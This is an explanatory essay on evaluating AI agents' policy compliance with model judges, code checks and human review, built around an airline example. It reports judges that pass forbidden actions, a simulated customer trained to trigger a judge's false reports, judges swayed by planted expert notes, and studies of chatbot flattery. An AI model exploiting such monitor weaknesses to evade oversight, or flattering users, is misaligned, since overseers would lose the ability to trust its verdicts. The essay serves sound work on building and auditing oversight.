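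Missing evidence explains the false refusals much better than it explains the judge's false passes. Restoring the full transcripts changed the small judge's agreement with people by at most two percentage points. The judge still passed at least 10 of the 11 forbidden changes, even though the transcripts contained the relevant facts.

### One criterion at a time

Judges have done much better when each question covers a single criterion and states what would satisfy it. *SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 842 tasks built from "skills", written procedures for work such as correcting a bibliography. Two experts split compound requirements into single checks and gave each an explicit pass or fail condition. GPT-5.5 then applied the checks to the agents' actions and finished files.

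Li and colleagues compared 941 of these decisions, from 50 tasks carried out by Claude Opus 4.8, with human judgments. Two runs of the judge differed from the human verdicts on 3.6% and 3.4% of decisions (kappa about 0.90 for both) and from each other on 3.3%. Im's judge was far less accurate, even though it gave inconsistent verdicts on only 1.8% of episodes.

Roughly half of GPT-5.5's errors were probably consistent ones that repeating the question would not remove. Its two runs disagreed with each other about as often as either disagreed with the human verdicts. If all its errors were random, the runs would have disagreed with each other about twice as often.

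*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested rules for chatbots, such as not claiming to have a body and not flattering the user. Claude Opus 4.6 judged one reply against one rule at a time. On 90 replies, its kappa with six annotators was 0.71, close to the annotators' 0.76 with each other. On 180 new replies, 20 for each of nine rules, Claude's kappa was 0.65 and the annotators' was 0.73.

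Two other judges answered the same questions less well, with kappas of 0.59 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.44 for GPT-5.4. Huang and colleagues had revised the wording of the rules until Claude's verdicts matched their own reading, which may have given Claude an advantage. Results also varied a lot by rule:

| The reply must not | Two people | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invent a personal life | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
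| Express emotions as its own | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Try to prolong the conversation | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| Flatter the user | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Defer to the user's mistaken claims | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

Each row is based on only 20 replies, so small differences mean little. Still, the rule the judges applied best concerns something visible in the words of the reply, such as a mention of the chatbot's childhood. To recognize flattery, a judge has to decide how much praise the user's message deserved. Applying the airline's ban on subjective comments takes similar judgment, so judges will probably do worse on it than on checking whether the customer wrote "yes".

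People agreed equally well about whether replies tried to prolong the conversation and whether they invented a personal life, but GPT-5.4 was far worse at judging attempts to prolong the conversation. In a larger comparison of judges, GPT-5.4 flagged 79.3% of the replies checked for such attempts, while Claude flagged 49.3%. A particular model may therefore misapply a rule that people find clear.

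### Four narrow questions that went wrong

Mishra and colleagues found a much larger gap of this kind. At first, a model judge checked four of their 20 flight-booking rules. Each question was narrow. The judge received one rule, the relevant part of the conversation and the tool evidence, and returned a label with a one-sentence reason.

Two people labelled 208 cases under these four rules and disagreed about one, for a kappa of 0.985. The judge matched them on 39.6% of cases, with a kappa of 0.084, while a program that never reported a violation would have matched them on 80%. The judge reported violations in 159 of the 207 cases on which the people agreed, and the people found violations in 42.

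| Rule | Share of reported violations that people confirmed |
|---|---|
| Mention premium options when available | 65% |
| Do not reveal internal pricing | 18% |
| Suggest a round trip when appropriate | 12% |
| Obtain explicit confirmation before changing data | 0% |

The confirmation rule applies only when the agent changes stored data, and this agent rarely did. In tests with three versions of the simulated customer, it made 1,222 searches and only 18 holds or bookings. The judge reported missing confirmations when there was nothing to confirm. Code could have checked for a state-changing call first and run the judge only if it found one.

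In an earlier test on 50 conversations, repeated calls to the judge had agreed on more than 90% of labels, which showed that the judge was consistent but not that it was right. Its mistakes then affected an experiment in which Mishra and colleagues trained models to play customers who would provoke violations, with the judge's verdicts as part of the reward. Under one training method, the number of confirmation violations the judge reported rose from 133 to 302, but code confirmed none of them. The simulated customer had become better at triggering the judge's mistake.

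The researchers then moved all four rules to code. The confirmation check now looks for a state-changing call with no explicit agreement before it, and the other three search the agent's reply for certain patterns and compare it with the tool results. Their best simulated customers had seemed to expose violations of 12 of the 20 rules. The count fell to 11 because the confirmation violations disappeared, but the ranking of the methods stayed the same. Both annotators were study authors, so an outside review of their labels would be useful, although the judge's errors on the confirmation rule are hard to attribute to the labels.

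### Code makes mistakes too

Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their new checks may miss violations that depend on meaning. For example, an agent could reveal internal pricing in words that match no pattern. A fair comparison has to count these errors as well as the judge's.

AgentRewardBench, a 2025 study by Lù and colleagues, compared expert labels on 1,302 attempts by web agents with the verdicts of 12 model judges and the benchmarks' own rule-based scoring. The rules under-reported success by failing attempts that the experts considered successful. The agents had no written policy to follow, so the result is better evidence about checking outcomes than about checking compliance.

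Final-state scoring had the same tendency in Im's study. It failed 9 of the 55 fully correct episodes, and on the task question, 11.2% of all episodes were false fails and 7.0% were false passes. Rules like these accept only the outcomes their author thought of. If a researcher treats the code's verdict as the truth, every false fail counts as an error by a judge that correctly passed the episode. Some of the 929 episodes that Im's judge passed and final-state scoring failed must be false fails, which is why the human labels were necessary.

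Once found, a mistake in a coded check is easier to correct than a mistake by a model judge. An engineer can fix the faulty line, rerun the check on old traces and see which verdicts change. Rewording a judge's question may fix one error and introduce others, so the engineer would have to compare the judge's verdicts with human verdicts again.

### Long traces

Answering a narrow question about an agent's actions can also require reading a long record. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that edit and run software. Some of its checks use a model to read the agent's log, and three people labelled 200 samples to test the model's judgments. The figures measure how often each judge matched the majority of the three people.

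| Question | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent read the listed files and no others? | 96.5% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| Did it change its working environment unnecessarily? | 92.5% | 98.0% | 74.0% |
| Did it waste computing resources? | 93.5% | 98.0% | 48.0% |
| Did it do what the task required? | 72.0% | 68.5% | 70.5% |

All three judges were weak on the last question. Do and colleagues attribute this to the judge having to follow every action through a long log and then decide whether the combined result meets the requirements. The other questions are about particular events, and two of the three judges answered them well. DeepSeek did slightly worse than chance on wasted resources, so a narrow question doesn't guarantee a good answer from every model. The high scores may overstate the judges' ability, because most agents rarely wasted resources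 and a judge could score well by usually answering "no".

Length alone doesn't explain these errors. *OSWORLD-PRO* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.6 models to judge the complete records of agents operating a desktop computer, sometimes with hundreds of screenshots in one request. It split each of 305 tasks into subgoals that the agent had to complete in order. For every step, the judge reported which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was possible, whether the step made progress, and whether it completed the subgoal.

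The table uses macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives "yes" and "no" answers equal weight, so a judge can't do well by always giving the more common answer. Sol is the largest GPT-5.6 model and Luna is the smallest. Both were run at their highest reasoning setting.

| Question about each step | Human | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal was the agent working on? | 98.4 | 97.0 | 97.7 |
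| Did the step complete it? | 97.6 | 94.3 | 93.3 |
| Did the step make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 | 52.8 |
| Was the subgoal possible? | 91.6 | 61.9 | 58.9 |

Both models came close to people in judging what the agent was doing and whether it had finished. Luna was nearly as good as Sol on both questions and cost about a sixteenth as much. But both models did badly at judging whether a subgoal was possible, and more reasoning made Sol worse. People labeled the subgoal impossible in 15.3% of cases, while Sol did so in 9.7% with no reasoning and 5.1% at the highest reasoning setting.

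Wang and colleagues suspect that this question is more subjective. Subjectivity may be part of the difficulty, but two people answering the question separately still reached a kappa of 0.847. The answer also depends on what the agent could have done, and the record shows only the actions it took. The same problem arises with the airline's rule that an agent may transfer a customer only if it "cannot" handle the request. Code can help by listing the actions that the tools and the policy allowed at that moment.

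### From single clauses to a whole policy

A judge that is good on single clauses can still be poor on a whole policy, because its errors accumulate. If it is right about each clause with probability *q*, and its errors are independent, it is right about all *n* clauses with probability

*q*ⁿ.

A judge that is right 96.4% of the time, like GPT-5.5 in *SkillForgeBench*, would get every clause right in about 67% of episodes with 11 clauses, and in about 21% with the 43 requirements that Kang and colleagues counted in the airline policy. Real errors tend to cluster in difficult episodes, so the true figures are probably higher, but they would still fall as the number of clauses grows.

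Li and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.5 judge the same 50 Opus 4.8 runs. Averaged over all the criteria for the finished work, the two judges' scores were close, at 78.0% and 82.2%. When a task had to meet every criterion to pass, Sonnet passed 30% and GPT-5.5 passed 52%. A verdict on a whole policy is also all-or-nothing, since one broken clause makes the episode non-compliant.

Model judges rank agents more reliably than they measure violation rates. Both judges put the three agents they scored in the same order. Huang and colleagues had three judges score 26 chatbots, and each pair of judges ranked them almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.96. Yet GPT-5.4 reported higher violation rates than Claude Opus 4.6 for every chatbot, by 2 to 13 percentage points. Judges may also favour related models. Compared with GPT-5.4, Claude was about four percentage points more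 lenient towards Claude Opus models than towards similar models from other companies, but comparing Claude with Gemini 3.1 Pro showed little sign of this.

An airline can therefore trust a judge more to tell which of two agents breaks the policy less often than to measure how often each one does, because the reported violation rate needs correcting for the judge's errors. For a verdict on a single episode, it is better to ask the judge about fewer requirements. If code decides all but five of the 43, the same judge, at 96.4% accuracy per requirement, would get all five right in about 83% of episodes.

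## When to accept a verdict and when to decide again

A judge that gets all five of its clauses right in 83% of episodes gets at least one wrong in the other 17%, and its output doesn't show which. An airline therefore needs rules for when a verdict stands and when somebody decides again. Courts deciding whether to defer ask who had the better evidence and whether the answer must be the same for everyone. Those questions are a good starting point, but an airline should also ask how serious a mistake would be.

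### A standard for each pair

| First decision | Reviewer | Standard | What prompts a fresh decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's claim about a record | Code | De novo | Any state-changing call that depends on the claim |
| Finding by code | Model judge | Close to substantial evidence | A message or tool result that can't be squared with the finding |
| Judge's verdict | Second judge | De novo, without seeing the first verdict | Low confidence, a costly action, or random selection |
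| Judge's verdict | Person | De novo, until the judge earns clear-error review on that clause | Two judges disagree, the record has a gap, the customer complains, or random selection |

Code should not rely on the agent's claims. If the agent writes that a booking is 20 hours old, code can easily look up the booking time. The airline also wants the 24-hour limit to apply identically to every customer, and courts decide questions of law afresh for the same reason.

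A judge that receives a finding from code should accept it unless the excerpt leaves no reasonable way for it to be true, for example if the code found no insurance but a later tool result lists some. The code read the stored field, while the judge reads a conversation in which the customer may have claimed something else. If the judge does find such a conflict, it should report it to an engineer rather than substitute its own answer, because a faulty check will be wrong in other episodes too.

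This deference should cover facts only. *Who Makes the Decision?* (Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audited a system that flags suspicious Bitcoin transactions, in which a model judge reads the evidence and writes a justification. When the evidence consisted of anonymous numerical features, the judge followed whatever risk score the researchers inserted. When the facts were explicit, stronger models decided correctly. So the judge's prompt should include facts such as "booked 13 days ago" and leave out ratings such as "high risk of violation". If a model extracted a customer's reason from the conversation, that reason is still a model's finding, even if code passed it along.

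Since a second judge and a human reviewer can read the same trace as the first judge, the choice between clear-error and de novo review depends mainly on cost. A fresh reading by a second judge costs little, but a person's time is expensive, and saving it is the main argument for clear-error review. Under that standard, the human reviewer reads the messages the judge quoted and changes the verdict only if she is firmly convinced it is wrong. Under de novo review, she reads the whole excerpt and decides before she sees the verdict. If the dispute is about what the clause means, the question goes to the policy's owner, with no deference to the judge.

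### Earning deference on one clause

An appeal court overturns a trial judge's factual findings only for clear error. It defers to her because of her office, without checking how often she has been right. A model has no such office, so the only basis for deferring to it is its measured accuracy on the clause in question, since the same model can be excellent at spotting one kind of violation and poor at another.

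Suppose the airline will defer to a judge that is right at least 95% of the time. A judge with exactly that accuracy would get 59 episodes right in a row with probability 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. A run of 59 correct verdicts is therefore just enough for the airline to be 95% confident that the judge meets its standard. Three mistakes in 100 episodes are too many, because at the same confidence level the true error rate could still be as high as about 7.6%.

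The judge has to pass this test separately on episodes that broke the clause and episodes that kept it. Otherwise, a judge that marks every episode as compliant would qualify wherever violations are rare. If one episode in 50 breaks the clause, people would need to read about 3,000 episodes to find 59 real violations. Planting faults in copies of correct episodes, as Mohammadi did, is less work, but planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones.

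The correct originals are as important to the test as the faulty copies. A small model with eight billion parameters flagged 397 of the 400 episodes Mohammadi gave it, both correct and faulty. It would have looked nearly perfect if tested only on the faulty copies.

The airline should withdraw this deference whenever it changes the judge model, the wording of the question or the owner's ruling, and test again.

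### Keeping the first verdict from the second judge

Unlike an appeal judge, a second model judge shouldn't read the earlier verdict, because models give such verdicts too much weight even when they can check the evidence themselves.

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files. Each judge assessed an agent's work twice, first without any hint and then with a false note that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion to the judge's. Across four judges and five datasets, the note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that had been correct. In one example, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved to their new location, but still failed the agent because it deferred to the supposed expert.

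In between two thirds and three quarters of these harmful reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion in its own words, and then deferred. Their reversal rate rose with the number of investigative steps they took. Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work reversed about one correct verdict in ten.

The effect was largest when the note came from a domain expert and smallest when it came from an earlier model judge, but substantial in both cases. On four of the five datasets, judges were also more easily persuaded to fail good work than to pass bad work. If an airline sends flagged episodes to a second judge and mentions the flag, the second judge will probably confirm some false alarms. Brown and colleagues tried simple remedies, which reduced the harm without removing it and also lost some helpful corrections.

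Removing the verdict from the prompt takes some care, because an earlier score can also reach a later judge as a metadata tag or a label from a previous stage (*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, 2026). Chaughule and colleagues found that hiding the risk score from their judge didn't make it independent, because an earlier agent had seen the score when it gathered the evidence, and its selection reflected the score. A second judge should therefore get the original messages, not an excerpt that the first judge chose.

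If the two verdicts match, the first can stand, though agreement is weaker evidence of correctness than it seems. If they differ, a person should decide, unless the second judge's measured accuracy on that clause is clearly higher.

### What agreement among judges is worth

One extension is to ask many judges and take a vote. *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark in which agents look for flaws in proposals for software changes, used nine judgments for each criterion, three each from GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. All nine agreed on 85.8% of nearly 40,000 yes-or-no decisions.

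Two people also labelled 852 of these decisions. A single judgment matched the first person 91.3% of the time and the second 88.5%, while the majority of nine judgments matched them 92.4% and 89.7% of the time. Using nine times as many model calls therefore raised agreement by just over one percentage point. The two people agreed on 89.6% of the decisions, so there was little room for improvement. Where they agreed, the majority matched them 95.8% of the time, which is good evidence that model judges can apply narrow, well-written criteria but weaker evidence for using panels.

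Voting helps most when judges make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far they do, using nine models from seven families and 1,000 pairs of sentences that 100 people each had labelled. The task was to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, *k* judges carry about as much information as

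*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent ones. Here φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2. Adding more would never have raised that above 1/φ, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimous and wrong. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and its best member on 71.8%.

Using judges from different companies doesn't solve this. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two replies was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Adding weaker open models to a panel of frontier models roughly doubled the amount of independent information. The three frontier judges were still more accurate than the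 mixed panel, at 93.3% against 91.5%, so greater independence doesn't always justify adding weaker judges.

A majority vote among gpt-4.1-mini with the policy, gpt-4.1-mini without it and gpt-4.1 without it would likewise have passed at least 10 of Im's 11 forbidden changes.

Disagreement between judges is a more useful signal than agreement, because a split vote can trigger human review of an episode. The analysis also has to count episodes rather than votes. Hossain and colleagues show that treating ten judges' votes on 100 items as 1,000 separate observations can make a difference look statistically significant when it isn't. In one dataset, this happened in 28% of the comparisons they simulated.

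### Escalating the uncertain cases

Instead of asking every judge about every episode, a company can ask a cheap judge first and send only its doubtful cases further. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, worked out how to do this with a guarantee. The company chooses the disagreement rate α it can tolerate, and the method looks for a confidence threshold λ such that

P(judge agrees with people | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α.

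The method starts with a very high threshold and counts the mistakes among the labelled cases that the judge would decide. From that count, it calculates the highest plausible disagreement rate. It then lowers the threshold step by step and stops before that rate exceeds α. Cases below the threshold go to a stronger judge with its own threshold, and any remaining cases stay undecided.

Models overstate their own confidence, so Jung and colleagues measured a judge's confidence by how far its answers agreed when it was given different sets of example verdicts. The sets imitated different human annotators.

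On a collection of chatbot conversations, GPT-4 alone agreed with people about 78% of the time. With a target of 85% agreement, the sequence of judges decided 63% of the cases and left the rest undecided. It met the target in 91% of 1,000 random trials, while GPT-4 with a threshold set from its observed agreement, without a safety margin, met it in only 54% of trials. The undecided cases were also harder for people, who agreed with each other on 81.5% of them, compared with 90.2% of the decided cases.

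Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, repeated the idea with newer models. JEV is a commercial judge that returns only a probability for each possible answer, with no text, and costs less than half a percent of GPT-6's fee. They accepted JEV's confident answers and sent the rest, 31% of 1,610 test pairs, to GPT-6. The combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much. On two new and harder kinds of task, it matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly but had to send 74% of the pairs to GPT-6, so it saved only about a quarter of the fee.

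The company has to set the threshold from its own cases. With about 100 local labels, including a safety margin when choosing the threshold cut the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45% to about 5%.

Neither study tested policy compliance, where the rarity of violations is likely to be a bigger problem. A judge that confidently passes everything can meet a target for overall agreement when violations are rare, so the airline would also have to use the share of violations caught to set its thresholds.

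Escalation also relies on the judge being unsure when it is wrong. JEV's confidence was less informative when the wrong answer was the more elaborately written one. Similarly, a judge may confidently pass a forbidden cancellation in a smooth, polite conversation. Low confidence should therefore be only one of the triggers for escalation. Irreversible or expensive actions should go to a second reader however confident the first judge is, and so should a random sample of everything else.

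More evidence can sometimes resolve a judge's doubt without human review. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), an uncertain judge first searches for relevant material and tries again, then flags the case for human review if it is still uncertain. For the airline, this could mean restoring messages cut by a length limit, like those missing from the digest given to Im's gate.

### People who accept too readily

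Sending a case to a person helps only if she judges it herself. Psychologists call the tendency to go along with a machine's answer *automation bias*, and Brown and colleagues and Chaughule and colleagues both cite research on it in other settings. Direct measurements of how often people accept a model's wrong verdict on an agent's compliance are hard to find, so the size of the problem here is uncertain. Reviewers are probably susceptible too, particularly late in a long queue of verdicts that mostly look fine.

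A well-written justification may make reviewers more likely to accept a wrong verdict. Chaughule and colleagues' judge cited regulatory clauses that didn't apply, and an automatic check accepted the citations because the quoted words appeared in the regulations. Even when a quotation is genuine, a reviewer still has to check whether it supports the verdict.

The simplest protection is to have people judge some episodes without seeing the system's verdicts. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) did this with 60 test cases from a system that decides whether new software is ready for release. The two reviewers agreed with the system on 66.7% and 63.3% of the cases, with kappas of 0.167 and zero. If they had seen the verdicts first, nobody could have told how much of any agreement came from the evidence.

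An airline can also measure over-acceptance by mixing verdicts it knows are wrong into the reviewers' work. Suppose reviewers accept 14 of 40 planted wrong verdicts (35%), but misjudge only 4 of 40 similar episodes (10%) when they decide without seeing a verdict. Seeing the verdict then adds roughly 25 percentage points to their error rate. Without a test like this, an airline whose reviewers upheld 98% of the judge's verdicts can't tell whether the judge is excellent or the reviewers have stopped reading the episodes.

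Any audit also has to include a random sample of passes. Many companies would check only the fails, since those have consequences for someone. In Im's data, the small judge gave a fail verdict to about 5% of episodes. A person who reviewed all of those perfectly would have corrected the few false fails but seen none of the false passes, which were far more numerous.

### Correcting a failure rate for the judge's mistakes

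Even if nobody can recheck every verdict, an airline can correct the overall failure rate for the judge's known errors. Let *c* be the judge's catch rate, the share of bad episodes that it fails, and *f* its false-fail rate, the share of good episodes that it fails. If the true failure rate is *F*, the judge will report

*r* = *cF* + *f*(1 − *F*),

and solving for *F* gives

*F* = (*r* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*).

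Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges.

Im provides the numbers for a worked example. They are for the question of whether the agent handled the request correctly, which isn't the same as compliance. People failed 43.2% of episodes and passed 56.8%. The small judge's false passes were 39.9% of all episodes and its false fails 1.8%, so both need new denominators:

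- **Catch rate:** the judge caught 43.2 − 39.9 = 3.3 points of the 43.2, which is 7.6%.
- **False-fail rate:** it wrongly failed 1.8 points of the 56.8, which is 3.2%.
- **Reported failure rate:** 3.3 + 1.8 = 5.1%.

The correction gives (5.1 − 3.2) / (7.6 − 3.2), or 43.2%. It has to give this result because the error rates came from the same labels. The estimate is less reliable when the airline applies those error rates to new episodes. The denominator is only about 4.5 percentage points, so each point of error in the reported rate moves the estimate by about 22 points. If the reported rate is 6.1% next month, the estimate rises to about 66%, and at 4.1% it falls to about 21%.

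Chance alone produces changes of that size. In a sample of 500 episodes, a reported rate of 5.1% has a margin of error of about 1.9 points, so the corrected rate could be anywhere from about zero to 86%.

The same calculation for gpt-5.6 Sol, which read the full transcripts, looks much better:

| Judge | Catch rate | False-fail rate | Reported failures | Effect of one point of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
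| gpt-4.1-mini | 7.6% | 3.2% | 5.1% | 22 points |
| gpt-5.6 Sol | 69.7% | 23.2% | 43.3% | 2 points |
| gpt-5.6 Sol with the policy | 100% | 73.9% | 85.2% | 4 points |

Sol without the policy reported almost exactly the true failure rate, but only because its false passes (13.1% of episodes) and false fails (13.2%) happened to cancel out. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a judge's 24 mistakes shifted the overall rate by only four percentage points. Such a judge can estimate the rate well even when many of its individual verdicts are wrong. This balance also depends on the true failure rate. If the airline improved its agent until only 10% of episodes failed, Sol would still report a failure rate of about 28%, and three quarters of the failures it reported would be false.

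A better judge needs much less correction. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 decided whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. It recognised 87.1% of the similar pairs and wrongly labelled 3.2% of the others as similar, so an error of one percentage point moves the corrected rate by only 1.2 points.

#### How many labels it takes

The catch rate and false-fail rate are themselves estimates. If the judge has scored *n* new episodes, and people have labelled *m*₁ bad ones and *m*₀ good ones to measure its errors, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

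[*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *F*²*c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *F*)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀] / (*c* − *f*)².

Lee and colleagues derive an equivalent formula. Judging more episodes shrinks only the first term, so eventually only more human labels can improve precision. They suggest starting with about ten labels of each kind and allocating the rest where they would reduce uncertainty most.

Correcting a judge's verdicts can give a less precise failure rate than ignoring the judge, so the two methods are worth comparing. Suppose people label 200 random episodes for the airline. From those labels alone, they can estimate a failure rate of 43% to within about 7 points. If they instead use the labels to measure Sol's errors and correct its verdicts, the estimate is good only to within about 13 points with Sol's error rates, even if Sol scores an unlimited number of episodes.

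Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, favours PPI++ when the judge is weak. PPI++ starts from the failure rate that people found in the labelled sample, then shifts it by part of the difference between the judge's failure rate on all episodes and its rate on that sample. With Sol, this would narrow the margin from about 7 points to about 6, the same improvement as adding roughly 55 human labels. With the small judge, it would help almost not at all but would do no harm.

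Lee and colleagues prefer the older correction because it still works when the share of failures in the labelled sample differs from that in live traffic, for example because someone added violations to the sample. This requires the judge to have the same error rates in both places. Fiedler found that a judge's error rates can vary with the model being judged. On biology questions, the difference between the judge's catch rate and false-fail rate was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. Applying one set of error rates to both made the better model look worse, with high confidence. An airline that replaces its agent therefore needs new labels, even if it keeps the same judge.

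Very small samples can give impossible results. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one of the judge's error rates on a film catalogue was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

### Combining the clause verdicts

An episode complies only if it keeps every clause that applies, so its verdict can't be an average. A simple rule takes the first line that fits:

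```
NON-COMPLIANT  if a tested mechanical check fails
NON-COMPLIANT  if a person has confirmed a judge's failure
UNDECIDED      if a judge's failure is awaiting review, or any
               clause is still REFER or NOT SHOWN
COMPLIANT      otherwise
```

In the running case, the first line applies no matter how clearly the customer agreed. If the booking is insured, the code returns REFER, so the judge's answer about the customer's reason decides a question the code left open and doesn't overrule anything.

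A judge's pass may still be useful evidence that a check is faulty. If a judge had kept disagreeing with the faulty baggage gate that Reddy and colleagues audited, an engineer would have had good reason to inspect it. If a check is wrong, the engineer should fix it and rerun it on all affected episodes, because letting the judge cancel its failures one at a time would leave the fault in place.

The second line requires a person because false fails accumulate. Suppose the mechanical checks together wrongly fail 1% of good episodes, and each of five judge questions wrongly fails 3%. If the errors are independent, the share of good episodes with at least one false failure is

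1 − 0.99 × 0.97⁵,

or about 15%. Once a judge has earned deference on a clause, the person can confirm its failures under clear-error review, which takes less time. Im recommends running a mechanical check alongside a judge but didn't test any rule for combining them, so an airline should try this one on labelled episodes first.

Any report should also keep results from code and from judges separate. In the Bitcoin system, the judge wrote a justification for each flag, so a reader would naturally assume it had made the decision. Chaughule and colleagues switched the components on and off in every combination and measured how much each one changed the chance of a flag. A fixed rule about the digital wallet's score received about 94% of the credit. Most of the judge's own flags fell on lawful transactions, and a later check cancelled them. The system's overall accuracy would not have shown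 the rule's share of the credit or the judge's mistaken flags.

This example uses an invented report on 1,000 cancellations. When people tested the judge, it caught 90% of the 100 episodes that broke the confirmation clause and wrongly failed 3% of the 200 that kept it.

| Source | Result |
|---|---|
| Code, eligibility clause | 38 violations (3.8%) |
| Judge, confirmation clause, as reported | 52 violations (5.2%) |
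| Judge, confirmation clause, corrected | 2.5%, with a 95% range of 0 to about 5.6% |
| Neither could decide | 17 episodes |

Adding the first two rows would give 90 violations, but that total would mix two very different kinds of evidence. The airline can start reversing the 38 ineligible cancellations now. A person needs to read the 52 violations the judge reported before anyone acts on them, because about 29 are probably false alarms.
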